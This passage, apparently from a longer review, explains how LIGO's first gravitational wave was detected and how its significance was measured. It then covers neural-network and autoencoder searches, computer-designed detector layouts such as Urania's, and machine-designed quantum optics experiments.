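The first program to flag the 2015 signal used no templates. Abbott and colleagues report that it searched for short bursts of any shape and flagged the signal within three minutes. It looks for extra power at the same time and frequency in both detectors. It then reconstructs the wave that would best explain both recordings, and gives the event a high score if the recordings agree and the wave leaves little of their power unexplained.

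The matched-filter search came afterwards. It found the signal with a combined ratio of 24, and then applied two further checks. One asks whether the power is spread across frequencies as the template predicts. A statistic called χ² is close to 1 if it is and larger if it isn't, in which case the program lowers the ratio ρ to

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\rho}{\left\{\left[1+(\chi^2)^3\right]/2\right\}^{1/6}}$$

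For example, a glitch with a ratio of 8 and a χ² of 4 gets a final score of about 4.5. The 2015 signal's ratio barely changed, giving a final score of 23.6. The other check requires the same template to match in both detectors within 15 milliseconds. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them, and the other 5 allow for errors in timing weak signals.

The collaboration still had to work out how often noise would produce such a score. Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves to record pure noise, and theory can't predict how often glitches will coincide. So the collaboration shifted one detector's data in time by much more than 10 milliseconds and ran the search again. A real wave no longer lines up with itself after the shift, so any coincidence must be an accident. Repeating this about ten million times turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years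 of noise. None of the accidental coincidences scored as high as the signal.

The program had sorted events into three classes by the length of the template, which gave noise three chances to produce a surprise. Dividing by three gives a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The chance of such an accident in 16 days is then

$$\frac{16\ \text{days}}{203{,}000\ \text{years}}\approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

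which corresponds to 5.1 standard deviations, or 5.1σ. The second-strongest event in the same data had a false-alarm rate of one in 2.3 years, and the paper did not claim it as a detection.

The search without templates reached 4.6σ, with a false-alarm rate of less than one in 22,500 years. It compared the signal only with other events whose frequency rises over time, as expected for two bodies spiralling together. When the collaboration dropped that condition, the result was still 4.4σ. This event was therefore strong enough to detect without knowing its shape, but most later ones have been weaker.

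Time shifts can't reveal a disturbance that reaches both detectors at once, such as a magnetic pulse. The team therefore shook the detectors and exposed them to sound, radio waves and magnetic fields to see how they responded. Judging by the sensors at each site, environmental disturbances could account for at most 6% of the signal's strength. None of these tests required an earlier recording of a gravitational wave.

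### Networks trained on calculated signals

Soon after the discovery, physicists began to train neural networks for the same task. According to Gebhard and colleagues, Daniel George and Eliu Huerta made one-second stretches of artificial noise, added calculated signals from black-hole mergers to some of them, and trained a convolutional network to identify the stretches that contained a signal. Hunter Gabbard and colleagues did something similar in 2018, and their network's results were very close to those of a matched filter on the same samples. Neither group needed recorded waves for training.

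It isn't surprising that a network can do this. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results, and a matched filter does the same with a template. In the 400-sample example, a unit whose weights are +1/20 and −1/20 in the right order would output the signal-to-noise ratio. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) contains a general proof. For any set of templates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, one can calculate weights that make a certain network output

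$$\max_{i=1,\dots,k}\ \langle s_i, x\rangle$$

for every recording *x*, where the angle brackets mean "multiply sample by sample and add up". This takes no training, so a network can recognise a gravitational wave without any examples, as long as theory supplies the templates. Further training can then make it better than the matched filter, meaning that it finds more signals for the same rate of false alarms. There is room to improve because relying on the single best template is not the ideal rule when many are possible, and because real noise contains glitches.

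Searching months of data is much harder than a one-second test. In *A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1–O3 Data*, Silver, Krastev and Berger (2025) searched LIGO's first three observing runs, from 2015 to 2020. For training, they took about 22 days of real noise from the second run and added calculated mergers to half of their samples, 480,000 in the largest training set. They also made several kinds of fake signal, which they labelled as noise. Some appear in only one detector, and others appear in both but too far apart in time or with masses that don't match. These fakes teach some of the networks that a real wave must appear consistently in both detectors, the fact missing from the teacher's answers in the earlier alarm example.

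The search used ten networks in sequence and found 57 of the 75 mergers that LIGO's catalogue lists for times when both detectors were running. Unlike the 2015 signal, the 18 it missed were weak overall, weak in one detector, or relatively low in mass. The search also produced 57 false positives, most of which the team could rule out by further analysis and inspection. With a threshold strict enough to remove all false positives, it found 41 of the 75 mergers.

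However, the catalogue affected the score. Silver and colleagues chose each network's threshold by how well it did in the search itself, so the score of 57 would probably have been somewhat lower on data they had never examined. The catalogue also comes from other searches, most of which used templates, so the networks couldn't get credit for a real merger those searches had missed.

### Why a network's confidence is not enough

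A network of this kind outputs a number between 0 and 1. Gebhard and colleagues argue that an output of 0.999 doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the signal is real, and that a convolutional network alone can't establish a statistically significant detection.

Part of the problem is that real signals are rare. Half of the training samples may contain a merger, but LIGO currently records only about one every two or three days, according to Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*. Suppose a network raises a false alarm in one of every thousand one-second windows of noise. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the network would raise about 86 false alarms a day, or roughly 200 for every real merger. This estimate is unreliable because in practice the windows overlap.

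Another objection is that a false-positive rate describes the network's performance on a whole set of samples, but physicists need to know how significant each event is. If the network only outputs "signal" or "noise", every "signal" gets the same level of confidence, whether it is barely visible or as strong as the one detected in 2015.

Gebhard and colleagues also worried about what the networks had learned. George and Huerta had always placed the peak of the wave in the last quarter of the sample, so a network could do well just by detecting a strong oscillation there. This would be the same sort of shortcut as the image networks' reliance on pixels around the border. Gebhard and colleagues constructed inputs that look nothing like a gravitational wave but that their own network confidently identified as one. They recommended using networks to pick out promising moments quickly and leaving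 the rest to established methods.

Their argument about significance is right, but it also applies to templates. A matched-filter search scores each event with a hand-tuned formula, and the score has no meaning until researchers compare it with the scores of time-shifted noise. They can do the same with a network's output if they keep the number instead of reducing it to yes or no.

Later pipelines did this. Silver and colleagues converted the network's output *p* into a score,

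$$S=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so that 0.99 becomes 2 and 0.999 becomes 3. They then shifted the data 100 times, in steps of two seconds, and ran the whole search on what they count as about 100 years of noise. This gave 6,273 false alarms, of which the highest scored 3.43. For a real event with a lower score, they could estimate the false-alarm rate from these counts. Above 3.43 they had to extend the trend beyond the data, so their most impressive rates (one is about one in 350,000 years) are much less certain than LIGO's figure for 2015, which rests on counted noise.

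A network called Aframe joined the live search during LIGO's fourth observing run, which ended in 2025. It learned from calculated merger signals added to real, time-shifted noise, as Gupta and colleagues describe. It contributed to 23 public alerts, all of which template searches also picked up. The template search GstLAL contributed to 250 candidates, according to *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (2026), but the comparison is rather unfair to Aframe, which ran only in the later part of the run and was built for heavy black holes. For black holes above about 25 solar masses, Aframe is about as sensitive as the template searches.

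Aframe's main advantage is cost. A live template search compares the data with around a million waveforms and can occupy 1,000 processor cores, whereas the latest version of Aframe needs one ordinary graphics processor. This version also looks for neutron stars, whose signals last for minutes, much longer than the 1.5 seconds that the original network examined. Gupta and colleagues solved this with theory. To a first approximation, the way the wave's phase changes with frequency depends only on the chirp mass ℳ:

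$$\Psi(f)=\frac{3}{128}\left(\frac{\pi G\mathcal{M}f}{c^3}\right)^{-5/3}$$

The program removes this predicted pattern from the data for each of 100 possible chirp masses. If one of these masses is about right, a signal that lasted for minutes shrinks to a few seconds, and a network much like the original can recognise it. In tests on data from the third run, the program is about as sensitive as template searches. People supplied the chirp mass, which is the kind of concept that Russell said machines would need to invent.

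### Looking for a signal of unknown shape

All of these networks learned from theory what a merger looks like. Anomaly detection is meant to work without that knowledge, usually with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Trained only on noise, it learns to reconstruct noise well but should reconstruct anything else, such as a gravitational wave, poorly. *Unsupervised Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in Gravitational Wave Data* (2024) uses the size of the reconstruction error to decide whether an event has occurred. Morawski (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Gravitational Waves data using Convolutional AutoEncoders*, tested the idea on real data containing confirmed gravitational waves that were not in the training data, and reports that it could detect them.

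The obvious weakness is that glitches are anomalies too, and they are far more common than gravitational waves. Morawski counts them among the things his method looks for. Training an autoencoder on typical noise does not teach it to distinguish between a gravitational wave from a black hole and a burst of scattered light.

*GWAK* (2023), short for "Gravitational-Wave Anomalous Knowledge", deals with this by adding some knowledge of what waves and glitches are like. It trains autoencoders on different classes of signal and glitch, and places each new event in a space according to how it resembles them. An event can count as wave-like without matching any particular template, for instance because it oscillates and looks similar in both detectors. The developers call the method semi-supervised because it learns from some known classes but is meant to find others. According to the review *Applications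 of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024), GWAK is about as sensitive to bursts as MLy, an earlier learned search, and can also pick out mergers.

The clearest figures on glitches come from a different system. Inguglia, Haigh and colleagues (2026), in *MADGRAV*, trained an autoencoder on 36 hours of noise from each LIGO detector, and then continued the training with calculated mergers added to some samples. The measured error in this second stage was

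$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}+2\,\max\!\left(0,\;3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}}\right)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing noise, which should be small. The second is a penalty that disappears once the network reconstructs signals at least three times as badly as noise, so the network learns to reconstruct mergers badly. This makes it a better detector, but theory has then partly defined what counts as an anomaly.

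Even so, the autoencoder couldn't reject glitches on its own. The pipeline adds three other kinds of network to do this, and also measures how well the two detectors' recordings match when one is shifted in time by up to 11 milliseconds. In the third observing run and the first two parts of the fourth, it found 47 of the 269 mergers that the catalogues list as confident detections. Among mergers with reasonably strong signals that both LIGO detectors observed, it found 8 of the 15 heaviest but only 3 of the 37 lightest. It also missed GW190521, a famously heavy merger from 2019. The autoencoder had flagged it, but 175 accidental coincidences in 405 years of time-shifted data ranked higher.

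In tests with calculated signals, MADGRAV needed a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 to 20 to find half of the mergers. Silver and colleagues' networks needed about 8 for heavier mergers, though with a much looser limit on false alarms. Like the 400-sample example, this gap suggests that knowing a signal's shape makes it easier to detect, but because the false-alarm limits differed, it doesn't accurately measure how much easier.

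Inguglia and colleagues also tested their own false-alarm rates by treating accidental coincidences as real candidates and checking whether the rates were correct. The original method had made events look 1.4 to 5.6 times rarer than they were, depending on the observing run. After they corrected the rates, one of the original 48 detections no longer qualified. This shows that a network's false-alarm rate can be wrong even when it comes from time-shifted data. Other teams could run the same test.

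Inguglia and colleagues cite two other approaches that avoid calculated signals more completely: autoencoders trained only on simulated noise, and searches whose training rewards coincidence between detectors. *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection* (2026) takes the second approach, relying on the fact that a real wave reaches both detectors rather than on knowledge of the wave's shape.

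### Have networks found anything new?

Deep-learning searches have found a few new candidates, all apparently mergers of a kind LIGO had already detected. The table shows the results of five searches. The figures for AresGW and Aframe come from a comparison in *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (Beveridge, McLeod and colleagues, 2025), which also reports the team's own search.

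| Search | Data | Events already in LIGO's catalogue | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Runs 1–3 | 57 | None claimed |
| AresGW | Run 3 | 39 | 8 |
| Aframe | Run 3 | 38 | 0 |
| Beveridge and colleagues | Run 3 | 31 | 1 |
| MADGRAV | Run 3 and most of run 4 | 47 | 0 |

The most substantial claim is in *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024), which presents eight candidates from AresGW. But candidates that only one search finds are hard to confirm. Beveridge and colleagues count 49 candidates from the third observing run that groups outside LIGO's catalogue reported, and independent searches agreed on only 10 of them.

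For example, they put the probability that their own new candidate came from space at 63%. The signal would involve an unusually heavy black hole. Its false-alarm rate is 27 a year, so noise should produce around 15 events at least as good in the roughly 199 days of data searched. The two figures are compatible because the probability also takes into account how many real signals to expect, but the team says the probability is quite uncertain. The signal in one detector was too weak for most template searches to consider, and the network hadn't trained on signals like that. The peak that triggered the detection also wasn't the largest one nearby, so it isn't clear what the network was responding to.

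*Machine Learning to assess astrophysical origin of gravitational waves triggers* (2025) reports a similar case. It uses machine learning to reassess events from a template search and gives one new candidate a 92% probability of being real, with a false-alarm rate of about 20 a year. I would not count either case as a discovery.

Simulations provide better evidence that learning adds something. Beveridge and colleagues run a matched filter first, then use a network to evaluate how the signal-to-noise ratio changes over time. When they added simulated mergers to data from the third run, their search found 23,238, while the best template search found 31,392. But 2,612 of the mergers their search found were missed by all five of LIGO's established searches. To check that this wasn't due to their choice of templates, they ran one of the established searches, PyCBC, with the same templates on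 three weeks of data. It added only 23 mergers that the five had missed, while the network added 348. So the network does seem to detect something that the usual formulas miss, at least in signals that follow the theory.

### Which examples the networks did without

This work clearly satisfies the first of the four meanings of "without training examples", because none of these methods needs a recorded gravitational wave to learn from. They need recorded noise, but a detector produces that as soon as it is switched on, and MADGRAV's autoencoder needed only a day and a half of it. A stray wave in the noise would do little harm because it would be a tiny part of the data. The 2015 signal lasted 0.2 seconds in 16 days of data.

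However, the people who built these systems had seen many recorded waves, and this influenced their choices. Inguglia and colleagues, for example, fixed their thresholds in advance and compared their candidates with the catalogue only at the end, but they had chosen the resolution of the network's input partly by measuring real events. A strict test would use only choices that someone could have made before September 2015. The early networks trained on artificial noise come close to meeting this standard, since they were built from a theory of mergers and a model of noise.

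Under the second meaning, which also rules out simulated signals, only autoencoders trained purely on noise and searches based on coincidence qualify. Such a system might well have caught the 2015 signal, which a conventional search without templates found in three minutes. At a similar signal strength, MADGRAV recovers between 69% and 79% of simulated mergers over a wide range of masses, but it was trained with simulated signals. Weaker signals are much harder to detect without using their expected shape, which LIGO's physicists had available.

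The third meaning, no description of the solution in anything the system has read, hardly applies to networks that take in only detector data. Their developers had read about the problem and built what they learned into the templates, the fakes and the choice of frequencies. For the same reason, no system here meets the fourth condition, which rules out all prior knowledge. Even the coincidence searches rely on the knowledge that a gravitational wave passes through the whole Earth and reaches both detectors within about 10 milliseconds of each other.

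## Designing and controlling a detector in simulation

Physicists took about half a century to get from the first suggestions of an interferometer to Advanced LIGO, which was sensitive enough to record a gravitational wave. Programs can now do parts of this work. One called Urania has searched for better detector layouts in simulation, and a neural network has controlled the tilt of the mirrors in LIGO's Louisiana detector for short periods.

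### Turning a layout into numbers

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, developed Urania with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of the LIGO Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025, estimates how many layouts one could build from a laser and a few mirrors and beam splitters.

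The first beam splitter has to go in the laser beam, and it can face either of two ways. By the team's count, this leaves three possible positions for a second beam splitter, then five for a third, and so on. Once *n* beam splitters are in place, there are 3*n* + 1 places to put the remaining *m* mirrors. For *N* components in total, the number of layouts is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N} 2^{n}\,(2n-1)!!\,\binom{3n+m}{m},\qquad m=N-n$$

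where (2*n* − 1)!! means 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1). Three components can form 225 layouts, five can form 59,759, and eight can form more than a billion. Many of these would be useless or equivalent to each other, but the count also leaves out every layout in which light travels in a ring. In sixty years, people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, an account by Adhikari's group.

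A search can improve a mirror's position gradually, but it can't add or remove a mirror gradually. The team got around this by using a large grid filled with components. Each cell has four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, which transmits light travelling one way and reflects light travelling the other way. Light enters the grid from three sides, and photodetectors measure what comes out of the fourth.

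Every component has an adjustable transmission, the fraction of light it lets through. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, and a beam splitter that reflects all the light acts as a mirror, so the search can change the layout by changing these numbers. If a mirror currently lets through half the light, the search can calculate how the detector's noise would change at 51%, then move the transmission in whichever direction reduces the noise.

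This saves a lot of work. A grid of three by three cells has 36 mirrors around its beam splitters, so there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to choose which ones to include, but 36 small test changes are enough to show which way to adjust every mirror's transmission. However, a search that only follows the slope can get stuck at a mediocre design that no small change improves.

The three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. With the right settings, the grid reproduces LIGO Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade with cooled silicon mirrors. The search space therefore includes one of the best human designs as well as a vast number of layouts nobody has tried.

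### What the search rewards

For any setting of the grid, Finesse, the simulator that gravitational-wave physicists already used, calculates the smallest strain that the detector could sense at each frequency:

$$S(f)=\frac{\text{noise at the output}}{\text{response of the output to strain}}$$

To find the response, the program slightly lengthens the horizontal distances while shortening the vertical ones, then does the reverse, as a gravitational wave would. The noise includes fluctuations in the laser and the quantum fluctuations that enter through every open port of the interferometer. The team set the laser fluctuations to the levels measured in LIGO's third observing run. Finesse treats the optics as a network and solves for its steady state. *A matter of perspective* (2025), by Finesse's developers, explains that this approach suits it best to systems that change slowly and respond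 in proportion to what disturbs them.

The search then tries to minimize an objective function, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal L=\int_{f_0}^{f_1}\log S(f)\,df+\alpha P_{\text{optics}}+\beta P_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the ends of the chosen frequency band. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise earns the same reward whether the noise was high or low. The two penalties, *P*, rise steeply when too much light passes through a component or hits a photodetector. The limit for a photodetector, for example, is 10 milliwatts.

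The program evaluates the noise at 100 frequencies. With fewer, Urania found designs whose noise dropped sharply only at the frequencies it checked. Such designs score well but would be useless as detectors. A search can exploit flaws like this in its objective, so the people who write the objective have to notice and fix them.

Other limits keep the designs close to what engineers could build. No light path may be longer than 4 km, each suspended mirror must weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and every component loses at least five millionths of the light. The team also capped how much the light could be squeezed. Squeezing reduces quantum fluctuations in one property of the light, such as its phase, but increases them in another.

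### How the search runs

Urania works on a pool of designs, repeating the following steps:

1. Fill the pool with thousands of grids with random settings. Some runs also start from Urania's earlier solutions for other frequency bands.
2. Choose a design, usually one of the better ones, but occasionally a worse one that might lead somewhere new. Change its settings slightly at random.
3. Improve the design by following the slope of the objective, using a standard algorithm that also estimates how the slope itself is changing. If the result beats the original, replace the original.
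4. In parallel, choose designs to simplify. Set a component's transmission to its maximum or minimum, and keep the change if it hardly affects the sensitivity. Add the simpler design to the pool.

About 1,000 of these improvement runs took place at once. In total, the search used roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor. For long stretches almost nothing improved, and then the noise fell quickly as the search found a new strategy and refined it.

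The automatic simplification removed most of the lasers and sources of squeezed light, but the designs were still hard to read. The team simplified three of them further by hand, replacing groups of components with simpler ones that did the same job and then optimizing the settings again.

### The layouts it found

Before comparing designs from the grid with Voyager, the team tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency band. If a design still did better, the improvement should be due to its layout, assuming the tuning had found roughly the best settings for Voyager. The table shows the largest gain in sensitivity at any frequency in each band.

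| Target | Band (hertz) | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager | Better layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use, including merging black holes | 20–5,000 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Mergers of black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Supernovae (exploding stars) | 200–1,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 800–3,000 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 39 |

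In the 10–30 hertz band, most of the improvement over the original Voyager came from tuning its settings. Gains averaged over a band are smaller than the peak gains. For supernovae, the best layout is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. Because the number of observable sources grows with the cube of the distance a detector can reach, it would observe about 3.8 times as many events. For neutron stars after a merger, the average gain is a factor of 4.1, which would allow almost 69 times as many observed events. The team gave up a factor of 2 in sensitivity to simplify this last design enough to understand it.

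Krenn and his colleagues published the layouts online as the "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo". They usually say there are 50, but the breakdown by band adds up to 59.

### A layout that people understood afterwards

The general-purpose layout uses two ideas to deal with quantum noise, which has two sources. Photons arrive at the photodetector at random times, which makes the measured brightness fluctuate. They also strike the mirrors unevenly, which moves them. This matters most at low frequencies, where a mirror has longer to move in each direction.

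Let *a*₁ be the fluctuation in the strength of the light entering the detector and *a*₂ the fluctuation in its phase (the position of its wave crests). When the light is stronger than average, it pushes the mirrors further, which delays the returning light. In simplified form, the light that comes out has fluctuations

$$b_1=a_1,\qquad b_2=a_2-Ka_1+s$$

where *s* is the gravitational-wave signal and *K* measures how strongly the light pushes the mirrors. A detector that measures only *b*₂ picks up the unwanted *Ka*₁. But *b*₁ contains the same fluctuation, so the right mixture of the two cancels it:

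$$b_2+Kb_1=a_2+s$$

*K* depends on frequency, so the detector needs a different mixture at each frequency. Urania's layout achieves this by sending the outgoing light through a 3 km filter cavity, a pair of mirrors that shifts the light's phase by an amount that depends on frequency. It also returns a little of the light to the interferometer, which improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4.

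The arms also look unusual, because each is fed by its own 36-watt laser, whereas Voyager has one 152-watt laser and a central beam splitter. But when the team swapped in Voyager's arrangement, the response stayed the same, so the gain seems to come mainly from what happens to the light after it leaves the arms. In simulation, hardly any of the fluctuations in the strength of the incoming light reached the output, as expected from the equations.

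Adhikari's team took months to work this out, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. Russian physicists had identified the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment. The arms resemble a scheme that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, once proposed. Urania had combined and extended ideas from the existing literature, none of which it had been given. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had had these ideas. That is far less than the gains in the table, which are for a future detector and count only part of its noise.

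To judge whether people understand a solution that a computer has found, Krenn and Champion (2026) adopt a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that people understand something when they can apply it in new situations without doing the full calculation. The general-purpose layout meets this criterion, since anyone with the equations above can see what a different filter would do. Many other solutions do not meet it yet, and the researchers still find many of the tricks "completely alien", according to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light.

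### What Urania was given, and whether it is deep learning

People gave Urania the laws of optics through the simulator, a stock of components, the limits on power and loss, and the goal, but no example designs to imitate. It meets three of the four conditions described earlier because it used no real examples, no simulated examples and no description of the solution. It fails the strictest condition, which rules out all prior knowledge.

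The stock of components already contained much of that knowledge. Physicists had spent decades learning to make squeezed light and use it in an interferometer. Urania could not have invented sources of squeezed light itself, but the team had put them at the edges of the grid.

Urania contains no neural network, though its method has a lot in common with deep learning. It adjusts many numbers at once to reduce a measured error, and the team says the grid was inspired by neural networks' ability to approximate almost any function. But the numbers Urania adjusts describe mirrors and lasers, and it produces a detector design, not a network that can handle new inputs. In 2023 Krenn and his colleagues described it as artificial intelligence. In a later abstract for *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, they wrote "intelligent computational strategy" instead, which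 seems more accurate. So Urania is evidence that a machine can design a detector without examples, but it doesn't show that deep learning can.

### A neural network in place of the simulator

Researchers began using deep learning when the simulator proved too slow. Finesse can't calculate the slope of the objective directly, so the search has to change each setting slightly and rerun the simulator each time. A grid with 169 settings needs 169 extra runs of about 1.2 seconds each, so a single step takes more than three minutes.

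In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict what Finesse would calculate. They began with a million random designs and Finesse's results for them. More than 95% of these designs were invalid, mostly because too much light hit some component. In each of five rounds, the team then used the network to improve 200,000 designs at once, checked a million of the results with Finesse, and added them to the training data.

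A network can calculate the slope for all its inputs at once. One step for 20,000 designs took less than 0.3 seconds. In the table, a lower number means a more sensitive detector.

| Adjustable settings | Best design with Finesse alone, after 5 days | Best design with the network | Time with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.25 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻²³ | 9 hours |
| 85 | 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.56 × 10⁻²⁴ | 16 hours |
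| 169 | 1.68 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴ | 26 hours |

The network did worse on the smallest grid and about 200 times better on the largest. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it used graphics processors as well as the ordinary processors that both methods used.

After the first round of training, the network had learned only from random designs, nearly all of them bad, but it led the search to valid designs far better than any it had trained on. It had learned enough about how the settings affect the noise to be useful well outside its examples. However, Finesse had to check the results. The layouts were also small and fixed in advance, and Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this limits them to rediscovering known designs. To compete with the best detectors, they would need more kinds of components and a network that can choose the layout.

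Other groups are working on the same bottleneck. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) suggests that even a rough network would help if it could weed out bad designs early. Krenn and a colleague (2025) presented a simulator that closely follows Finesse but calculates gradients directly, which may reduce the need for a neural network to stand in for the simulator.

Language models can also propose complete particle detectors. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), the models received the constraints and summaries of earlier high-scoring designs. Without special training, they consistently produced valid and physically sensible designs, though reinforcement learning found better ones. This suggests that a model can gain useful prior knowledge about instruments from text, but that it still benefits from a search.

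In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, improve the search procedure. The system starts from the 64 most similar layouts in a library of 15,409 earlier designs. Through repeated revision, the models arrived at a procedure that tests all 64 once, keeps four of the best and four very different ones, runs these eight for three minutes each, and narrows them to two and then one. On eight new layouts, the complete system had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional optimizer in the same time. All of this was done in simulation, and the layouts were again given. Unlike Urania, the system depends on a large library of earlier designs.

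### Three conditions, and the first interferometers

Krenn and his colleagues think their approach can work wherever there is an enormous search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective function. We can use these conditions to consider whether such a program could have come up with LIGO's design.

The components for a search space existed by the early 1960s, since the first laser dates from 1960. But people would first have had to decide to look for gravitational waves with light. The only detectors at the time were Weber's aluminium bars, and a program that searched over bar sizes and materials could not have found an interferometer, because its search space wouldn't have contained one. Urania's grid has the same limitation, as it can only produce designs made of mirrors, beam splitters and light.

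A simulator would have been a bigger problem. The fastest computers of 1972 performed tens of millions of calculations a second, hundreds of times fewer than a single modern processor core, so Urania's search would have taken one of them well over ten thousand years. The simulator would also have been less reliable. Carlton Caves did not explain until the early 1980s how quantum fluctuations enter an interferometer through its open port and how squeezed light could reduce them, so a program written in 1972 could not have discovered the benefit of squeezing.

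The objective has to specify the frequencies at which noise should be low. Weber's bars resonated at about 1,600 hertz, far above the frequencies of the 2015 signal, so a program set to minimize noise near 1,600 hertz might have designed an excellent detector for the wrong frequencies. The designers also had to know which kinds of noise to include. Weiss's 1972 noise analysis contained much of the information needed to write the simulator and the objective.

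Later improvements fit the three conditions much better. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, Drever added mirrors to the arms in 1983, and by 1991 others had proposed more mirrors to send light back into the interferometer from its input and output. Each step changed the layout of a known instrument with a known purpose. Urania's solutions contained many techniques that people had already invented, so it could plausibly have found some of these improvements. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the team knew about the techniques when they chose the grid's components.

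### Machine-designed experiments that people have built

Krenn had used the same approach on much smaller experiments. When he was a student in Vienna, his group couldn't work out how to set up a quantum experiment. He wrote a search program in a few hours, left it running overnight, and had a working design the next day, as Infobae reports. The program, MELVIN, combined ordinary optical components at random and kept useful combinations to build on. In early 2016 it produced a solution so strange that Krenn first thought the program had a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

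Its successor, Theseus, was orders of magnitude faster, according to the review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026). Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, which stand for things like photon paths and the links between them. The next version, PyTheus, starts with a graph that contains every possible connection, much like Urania's grid. It then adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the quantum state the experiment would produce and the desired one. *Anubuddhi* (2025) credits PyTheus with more than 100 experimental designs.

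One of these designs concerns entanglement, in which two particles share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. It starts with two entangled pairs and uses a measurement on one photon from each pair to entangle the other two. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to search for the best way to do this, the program returned a simpler design that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn was convinced it was wrong until a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. Quanta Magazine reports that in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and that it worked as intended.

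Krenn also lists a 2023 experiment, in which an undetected photon controls the interference between other photons, among the work that came out of computer-inspired ideas. People developed an idea suggested by a computer's solution, so this experiment is weaker evidence of machine design than the Nanjing experiment.

Krenn and colleagues reviewed this field in *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, September 2026). Infobae's coverage of the review mentions applications to fusion reactors, particle detectors and electron microscopes. Krenn told reporters that these programs search systematically through possible set-ups instead of imitating earlier ones, and that people still have to define the goal and the limits, such as the maximum cost.

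Some of the newer work does use deep learning. Arlt and colleagues trained a language model to write a general recipe for a family of quantum experiments, whereas PyTheus designs them one at a time. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports that some of its working designs were previously unknown.

### What the simulations leave out

Unlike the optical experiments, which fit on a table, a gravitational-wave detector has arms kilometres long. Neither the Urania paper nor the two research groups' accounts report a hardware test of any Urania layout. A few of the layouts could become upgrades to existing detectors after successful tests, according to the Space.com article *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*.

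One reason for caution is that the main comparison with Voyager counted quantum noise and laser noise, but not thermal noise from the motion of molecules in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 metres and optimized the designs again. Longer cavities allow a wider beam, which averages the motion over more of the coating. Even so, the general-purpose layout would need better coatings to get its full advantage at low frequencies.

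The team also tested how the designs would perform with slightly imperfect components. They shifted all the settings at random by up to about one part in a thousand, then readjusted the ones that operators can change in a finished detector, such as laser power. The designs lost some sensitivity, but the team didn't consider the loss unreasonable.

Urania's simulations also assumed a perfectly shaped beam, but tiny bumps on the mirrors and heat from the laser distort real beams. Finesse can represent such distortions, and the team suggests including them in future searches. Using two separate lasers would be difficult because their waves have to stay precisely in step, though engineers might be able to split one laser instead. *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming* (2022) treats suspensions and electronics as design problems that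 need their own, more detailed simulators.

Nobody yet knows whether engineers could hold the mirrors of these new layouts in place. It is difficult enough in LIGO.

### Holding LIGO's mirrors still

Tides and ground vibration disturb LIGO's mirrors roughly ten trillion times as much as a strong gravitational wave does. The pendulums holding the mirrors filter out most of the disturbance above 10 hertz, but below about 3 hertz LIGO needs active control. Sensors measure how far each mirror has tilted, and a controller uses actuators to push it back. The laser makes this harder because several hundred kilowatts of light circulate in each arm, enough to twist the mirrors and make some of their motions unstable.

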